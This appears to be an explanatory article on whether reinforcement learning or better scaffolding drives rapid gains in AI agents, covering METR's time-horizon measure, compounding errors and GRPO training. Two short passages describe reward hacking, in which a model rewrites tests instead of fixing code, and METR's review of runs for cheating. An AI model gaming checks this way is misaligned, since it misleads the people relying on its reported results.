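# Reinforcement learning and scaffolding as causes of rapid gains in AI agents' abilities

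## What an agent is and what could make it improve

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next action. People use agents to write and repair software, search the web, analyse data and, increasingly, do parts of AI research.

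Agents can finish much longer tasks than they could two years ago. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. The two most common explanations for the growth are reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, which changes the model itself, and better software around the model. Their effects are hard to separate because developers tend to change both between releases, along with several other things.

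### The model, its training and its scaffold

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights so that it predicts the next token more accurately. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about programming, law and chemistry but has not yet been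 trained to carry out a task from start to finish.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, from instruction to final result. The score can reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer matches the known answer or the code passes its tests. A score from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. An environment is a task together with the tools, files and checker an agent needs to attempt it. A model can learn to exploit loopholes in the checks and get the reward without doing the task, for instance by rewriting the tests instead of the faulty code. Researchers call this reward hacking.

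After training, the weights stay fixed and people use the model. Every token it produces takes some computation, and the total is its inference compute. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Running the same model many times on the same problem uses more. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results for the reasoning model o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students. The same model solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, 83% with 64 attempts and a vote on the answer, and 93% with 1,000 attempts ranked by a learned scoring function. The share of problems solved in one attempt is called Pass@1. Pass@N is the share solved in at least one of N attempts, which is a more generous measure because in practice something still has to pick out the right attempt.

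A bare model can only produce text. The scaffold, which some developers call the harness, is the software that turns that text into action. It supplies tools, prompts and memory, and it runs the loop.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a booking site that rejects 29 February as a date. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a request, and the table below follows that design.

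| Step | What the model does | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | Builds the prompt: general instructions, descriptions of the tools, rules about which folders the agent may change, the current folder, and the programmer's request |
| Read the files | Writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and the command to run | Runs the command, captures the contents of the file, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model |
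| Run the tests | Writes a call that starts the test suite | Runs the tests and returns the output, including the error message from the one that fails |
| Edit | Works out from the error that the leap-year rule is wrong, and writes the corrected lines | Checks that the agent may write to this folder, and saves the change to disk |
| Run the tests again | Writes the same test call as before | Runs the tests and returns the output, which now shows no failures |
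| Stop | Writes an ordinary message saying that dates in leap years now work | Finds no tool call in the message, ends the loop, and shows the message to the programmer |

The model only produces text, and the scaffold does everything else, including accessing the disk. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the same division, in which the model reasons at each step and the scaffold handles the rest, including deciding when the loop is done. Bolin's account is more precise about how the loop ends. The scaffold applies a fixed rule that a reply without a tool call ends the turn, so the model's output triggers the stop. If the model outputs a success message without a tool call before the task is finished, the turn will therefore end too early unless the scaffold has an extra check.

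The prompt also grows at every step, because each new request to the model contains the whole record so far. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take into account at once. Six steps use only a small part of it, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and fill it. Codex handles this through compaction. When the record passes a certain length, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version, and the agent continues from that. If the shorter version omits a detail from an early error message, the model has to find that detail again or work without it.

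### From prompting loops to trained agents

Models were run in this loop before they were trained for it. In October 2022, in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a prompt and a few lines of software to make an agent out of PaLM-540B, a large Google model that nobody had trained to be one. They left its weights unchanged and showed it a handful of worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions and their results. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, one or two examples in the prompt were enough to beat systems that other researchers had trained on thousands of task instances or more, by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively. Results on factual questions were mixed. ReAct beat reasoning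 without actions at checking claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on questions that combine several Wikipedia passages (27.4% against 29.4%).

Developers at the time used RL mostly to make models helpful in conversation, as with ChatGPT; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates the turn towards reasoning and autonomy to 2024. That September OpenAI released an early version of o1, which had learned through RL to reason at length before answering, and reported that its scores rose with both more RL and more time to think. In January 2025 the company DeepSeek published its own method, in which Guo and colleagues applied RL with verifiable rewards directly to a base model and raised its Pass@1 on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished product, DeepSeek-R1, could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. It had also had little RL on software engineering,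 where checking each attempt takes a long time, and was not much better at it than its predecessor. Guo and colleagues thought an environment for tool use would not be hard to build and expected the next version to benefit from one. Training on tool use followed. In October 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) listed agentic abilities alongside long reasoning among the things that RL makes possible, and reported that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3.

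### Five possible causes

Suppose that a year later a new version of the agent repairs the booking site in half the steps, or repairs a much nastier bug that defeated the old one. Any of these could be the reason:

- More pretraining. The base model is larger, or learned from more or better text, and so it knows the date library and misreads unfamiliar code less often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits larger training runs with most of the past decade's gains, but judges that since January 2025 improvement has come increasingly from later training and from computation at the time of use.
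- More RL. The model has attempted thousands of bug fixes with tests as the checker, and its weights now favour habits that earned rewards, such as running the tests before changing anything.
- More inference compute. The model reasons for longer before it edits, takes more steps before it gives up, or makes several complete attempts from which the scaffold selects one.
- A better scaffold. The weights are the same, but a new search tool finds the right file at once, or compaction now preserves the error message that matters.
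- Faster research. AI writes code and runs experiments for the people who build AI, so all of the improvements above arrive sooner.

Faster research can improve an agent only indirectly, through a better model, a better scaffold or cheaper computation. Adding it to the other four causes as a separate contribution therefore counts the same gain twice.

The remaining four also overlap. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who studied how much scaffolds matter, count majority voting and picking the best of several attempts as parts of a scaffold. OpenAI, in its AIME figures, treats the same techniques as ways to use more computation on a fixed model. Both classifications are defensible, so a gain from voting can be attributed to either scaffolding or extra computation.

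Some of the causes also depend on each other. RL can only reward what the model already produces at least occasionally, and Guo and colleagues think their method worked partly because the pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code that the base model could already generate plausible solutions. RL also depends on inference compute. The model's answers grew longer during training without anyone asking for it. Late in the run, at step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and the score jumped. If the limit had stayed the same, the same amount of RL would probably have looked less effective.

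Scaffold and training interact in the same way. Yao and colleagues tested their loop on smaller versions of PaLM, and with prompting alone it did worst of the four methods they compared. After further training on just 3,000 successful examples (by imitation, not RL), it did best of the four, and the smallest model with this training beat every prompting method on a model nearly eight times its size. Someone who tested the loop only on small models without this training would have had reason to reject it. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the scaffold can help some models and hurt others on the same benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). They speculate that a company that trains its model inside its own scaffold, as Anthropic could do with Claude and its coding tool Claude Code, may gain an advantage that outsiders cannot easily copy.

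The gain from RL can depend on how much reasoning the model is allowed, which makes it hard to attribute an improvement to either one. For example, a hypothetical model might solve 20% of a benchmark with neither RL nor long reasoning, 25% with long reasoning alone, 30% with RL alone, and 70% with both. RL then adds 10 points (30 − 20) when reasoning is kept short and 45 points (70 − 25) when it can run long. Both figures are correct, so the scores don't determine a single way to divide the 50-point total between RL and inference compute. A claim that RL "caused most of the gain" means little unless its author states how the other factors were set.

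### Three grades of evidence

Evidence about these causes comes in three grades: controlled comparisons, observed trends, and arguments or forecasts.

In a controlled comparison, an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Khatri and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems with different design choices. When they used higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, their estimate of the best pass rate the training could ever reach rose from 0.52 to 0.61. There is little doubt that the higher precision caused the increase, but it is unclear how far the result generalizes, since this was one fairly small model doing mathematics, with no tools and no loop. A comparison also rules out only the causes it holds fixed. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, has a leaderboard on which every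 model runs in the same minimal loop with only a command shell. A gap between two models there does not come from a difference in scaffolds, but it could come from pretraining, RL or longer reasoning, because the models may differ in all three.

An observed trend is a pattern in results over time, without controls for other factors. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted curves to four measures of progress and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The speed-up seems to come from reasoning models. These results cover frontier models, which few researchers could afford to experiment on. But reasoning models brought more RL and longer chains of thought at the same time, so the timing alone cannot show how much each contributed.

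Arguments and forecasts rely on assumptions to get from data to a conclusion. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and using standard economic models, Kwa infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at the company gets done. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. People's own estimates of how much AI helps them also belong in this grade, because people have to imagine how their work would have gone without it. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR is wary of such answers because people in its early 2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on their working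 time by 40 percentage points on average.

A single study can contain more than one grade of evidence. In autumn 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the company's models are improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The doubling is an observed but imprecise trend, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks. The 80% figure is a tentative judgement about causes, so it should be classed as an argument. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning behind it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

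## Measuring how fast agents are improving

Ordinary benchmarks are poor measures of progress over several years. Models soon answer almost every question on a benchmark, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. A test that GPT-2 could partly pass in 2019 would be useless for comparing the agents of 2026.

METR, a research nonprofit, avoids this problem with the time horizon, which puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method.

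### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The March 2025 study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. These include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and writing a script to convert data between two formats, given only examples of the conversion (56 minutes). The last seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every task.

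Kwa and colleagues then timed people doing the tasks. The testers had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours instead of two and a half. For the 21 tasks without human times, the researchers used their own estimates.

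Next, each agent attempted each task about eight times. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set a threshold based on human performance, so that every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR's current procedure, described on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses six attempts. Before the main test, staff try the model on a small separate set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to ability. A time horizon therefore describes the combined performance of a model and its scaffold.

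The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. For an agent with time horizon *h* and a task of length *t*, the formula is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The fitting procedure chooses the *h* and β that best match each agent's record. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the formula to 80% and solving for *t* (with natural logarithms) gives the 80% horizon, *h* × e^(−1.39/β).

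In August 2025, for example, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.81. The curve through them predicts a success rate of 94% on five-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, although people often take it to mean that the agent works alone for two hours. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the human did. A developer cannot lengthen the horizon by stringing small jobs together. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone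 who remembers the earlier attempts.

### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. Horizons doubled every 207 days, or about every seven months. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. o3 was clearly above the line, which suggested that growth had sped up. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

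Results from a revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, supported the same conclusion. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, bringing the total to 228, and retested 14 of the models.

| Tasks and models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| Original suite, models since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
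| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | not given |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | not given |

The drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days comes largely from the change in tasks. Both figures cover the period since 2023 and mostly the same models. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. These changes make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty and considers the new suite better, but there is no uniquely correct mix of tasks. A difference of about 20% between two published doubling times may therefore be weak evidence about the models.

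In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements again, adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on a handful of tasks that call for judgement.

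If these figures are right, agents have improved faster than originally forecast. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from a 40-hour week to 167 hours takes just over two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027, and even at the old pace of seven months, they would do so in early 2028.

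### How much weight the numbers can bear

The longest horizons are the least certain, because they rest on very few tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only five of them. Estimates are also less stable when an agent solves most of the long tasks, because its 50% point then lies near or beyond the end of the data, and a few successes or failures can move the curve a long way. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The longer tasks in the November update address this, but Faisal reports that most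 of the human times in the new suite are also estimates.

Uncertainty in the human times affects the trend much less than it affects the horizons themselves. If every task really took people twice as long as METR estimates, every agent's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recomputed the results while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, since the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

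An error that grows or shrinks with task length could still change the trend. For example, if METR's strongest testers tended to take the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average tester's, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

The time-horizon scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost steadily elsewhere. A tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a tenfold jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

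On Time Horizon 1.1, an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of one hour. The leading models therefore crossed the flat stretch of the scale between those two releases, which may explain some of the fast growth measured since 2023. It does not explain later growth, which took place on the steeper part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

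METR's staff also have to decide which successes are real and which come from reward hacking. METR says it uses language models, keyword searches and people to look for suspicious runs, and that several human reviewers then decide whether to re-score them. A stricter definition of cheating gives a shorter horizon, especially for models that cheat often. Some of the tasks that METR changed or removed for Time Horizon 1.1 had been too easy to exploit.

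An agent's time horizon may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's testers come to each task without background, much like a new employee. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's own software issues, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A "two-hour" agent may therefore replace only 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the project. Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback or those where the agent had to seek out information nobody had pointed it to. But their scores improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, so METR's fairly tidy suite gives only weak evidence that progress is slower on messy work.

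### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The time horizon covers a narrow set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader and draws on 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all 41, so Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty by comparing those that the same models have been tested on. If models that score 90% on one benchmark tend to score 30% on another, the second is harder, and a third benchmark that shares some models with the second can be placed on the same scale. A model gets a higher ECI if it does better on harder benchmarks. Old benchmarks that every new model passes still help to place older models on the scale.

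ECI units have no natural meaning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. To make a value easier to interpret, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI into an expected score. Nguyen and Fithian write that giving up an outside unit such as human time lets Epoch AI combine many kinds of test but makes the result harder to interpret.

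Because the two measures use different units, the same progress can look linear on the ECI and exponential on the time horizon. The best ECI has risen by a steady number of points a year since the first reasoning models, while the time horizon has grown exponentially. In METR's formula, success depends on the logarithm of the horizon, so adding a fixed amount to an agent's ability multiplies its horizon by a fixed factor.

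Some forecasters use this relationship to estimate an untested model's METR horizon from its ECI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, compares these estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their employees give to AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

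This is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of how an agent will perform in an office. It is weaker evidence that the chart is wrong about its own tasks, because Naam is comparing a different mix of work with a converted figure. Horizons at 80% are also extremely sensitive to tasks that an agent cannot do at all. If a fifth of employees' requests were impossible for the agent, perhaps because it lacked access to some system, it could do the rest perfectly and still succeed only 80% of the time. Naam replies to an objection about impossible tasks, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how common they are.

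### Why small gains in reliability lengthen tasks so much

A calculation helps to explain how the length of tasks agents can complete can double every few months while scores on many short tests rise by a point or two. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent's chance of completing the task is then *p*^*n*. It succeeds half the time when *p*^*n* = 0.5, so the task length at that success rate is *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*).

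| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising an agent's per-step success rate, *p*, from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can complete. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies that length by ten. When *p* is near 1, the 50% length (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time) is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

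In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look like it is stalling. The length of tasks an agent can finish can keep growing exponentially even as gains in per-step accuracy shrink. They argue that if an agent's value depends on the length of the tasks it can finish, further spending on larger models could pay off even when scores on short tests have nearly stopped rising.

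Those gains are still not easy to make. Going from 99.9% to 99.95% adds only 0.05 percentage points, but it requires eliminating half of all remaining errors, and the next doubling of task length requires eliminating half of what is left. The calculation shows how a falling error rate lets agents complete longer tasks, but it doesn't explain why the error rate has fallen so far and gives no reason to expect it to keep falling.

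Sinha and colleagues also tested how task length alone affects models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure came from carrying out the steps. All but the two smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones were already almost perfect at a single step.

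At 15 turns, the formula would imply a success rate of about 95% per step, well below the near-perfect accuracy the models showed at the start. The formula assumes a constant rate, but the models made more errors as they went on. To see why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a controlled number of mistakes, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone reduces it. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added mistakes. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue a faulty record with more mistakes.

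Letting the models reason before answering stopped self-conditioning, while making them larger did not. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432. Adding up numbers is much simpler than repairing software, so these figures should not be read as time horizons. They show that a model can fail at a long task even when it can do each step.

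### Testing the half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same mathematics to METR's data, using minutes of human work instead of steps. Ord proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, like radioactive decay, with its 50% time horizon as the half-life. On this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of one day has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

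Judged by eye, Ord's curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve did, and it needs one number for each agent instead of two. Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison but called for one. If the model held, users could estimate how long a task they can give an agent when they need it to succeed more than half the time. The horizon for 90% success would be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% about a seventieth. If horizons doubled every seven months, agents would reach any given task length at 99% reliability about four years after reaching it at 50%.

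The constant-failure-rate model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times its 50% horizon. In METR's August 2025 figures, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, a ratio of only 0.18. The model would have given an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The table below compares the two curves for GPT-5 at other task lengths, given that both are at 50% at 137 minutes.

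| Task length | Constant failure rate | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |
| 24 hours | under 0.1% | 13% |

GPT-5 was thus less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and more reliable on long ones. Errors that build up over time, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, cannot explain this. If the failure rate rose during a task, success would stay high at first and then fall quickly, and the ratio would be above 0.32.

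Two tasks that both take a person two hours can differ enormously in difficulty for an AI, which explains an agent's partial success at a given task length better than chance does. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin flip, the agent would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64.

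Mixing hard and easy tasks can lower the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon even if Ord's model is exactly true of each task. In a made-up example, an agent has a constant failure rate throughout each task, but its half-life is 35 minutes on the hard half of the tasks and 30 hours on the easy half. On 25-minute tasks, it succeeds 61% of the time on the hard kind and 99% on the easy kind, or 80% overall. Its overall success rate falls to 50% when tasks take about 2 hours 26 minutes, because it then fails nearly all the hard ones and completes nearly all the easy ones. The ratio is therefore 0.17, very close to GPT-5's. Ord anticipated this, and pointed out that averaging over tasks with different failure rates produces a success curve that falls more slowly at long task lengths.

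The ratio is an unreliable test because METR's estimates of it have changed. Ord used 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 figures for the same model as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36, which is slightly above Ord's prediction. That month METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Too much regularization can make the curve too flat and the ratio too low, so the correction may account for the change. The GPT-5 figures predate the correction. The evidence that the same agent always solves some two-hour tasks and never solves others does not depend on the ratio, and is the stronger reason to doubt that a single half-life describes an agent.

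The horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed at a particular job. Running an agent again is worthwhile if it fails at random half the time, but not if it always fails on that kind of task. In the second case, the user would do better to find out which kinds of task it fails on.

### When agents can recover from errors

Programmers usually notice and fix what they break, and so do many agents, but the compounding calculation treats every mistake as fatal. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and catches half of its errors before they do lasting harm. Only 0.5% of steps then end in failure, and the 50% length rises from 69 to 138 steps. If it catches 90% of its errors, the length is 693 steps, the same as for an agent that makes a tenth as many errors but catches none. Catching more errors can therefore make an agent's time horizon ten times longer, even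 if it makes errors just as often.

Some direct evidence suggests that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and by o1, and classified why each attempt failed. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it solved more of the easy ones, but the fall in repeated actions is large.

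In METR's data, human success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Ord's model would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. Mixing strong and weak testers in one curve could also produce this pattern, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does for agents. It is unclear from the data which explanation is correct.

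*The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that models asked to reconsider an answer sometimes replace a correct one with a wrong one, and recommends that evaluators count spoiled answers as well as repaired ones. In the example above, an agent that corrects half of its errors but spoils 0.5% of the steps it had got right would still fail on about 1% of steps, the same as without checking. Recovery works best when something outside the model, such as a failing test, shows that a step went wrong. A scaffold can provide that signal by running the tests after every edit, and training can make the model more likely to act on it.

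## Training an agent by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks

When a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks inside the agent loop. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Build environments and their checkers.
2. Choose tasks that the current model solves some of the time.
3. Let the model attempt each task several times. These rollouts form a group.
4. Score every rollout with the checker, for example 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.
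5. Compare each score with the others in its group. The result is the rollout's advantage, which is positive for better-than-average attempts and negative for worse ones.
6. Change the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage, and less likely to write those in rollouts with a negative one.
7. Repeat from step 2 with the updated model.

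### Building and choosing tasks

Developers can build environments for software tasks from the history of public projects. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how the team behind the Chinese open-weight model of that name did this. The team collected problem reports together with the code changes that resolved them, and used software to install a working copy of each project. It then identified the tests that fail before the change and pass after it, and those that pass both before and after. An agent solves the task if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The team built more than 10,000 environments this way, from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. For command-line tasks, it had language models draft the tasks, build the environments and write the tests.

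Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build environments. Several wanted the current model to solve a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. If the model never solves a task, training has no successful attempts to reinforce, and the task may be impossible. One interviewee would still include some tasks with a 0% success rate, since the model may start to solve them later in the training run. Developers might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

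### From scores to weight changes

Steps 5 and 6 usually follow group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 and later used to train DeepSeek-R1. For a group of *n* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the advantage of rollout *i* is:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

Suppose an agent attempts the leap-year bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other results give the following advantages:

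| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

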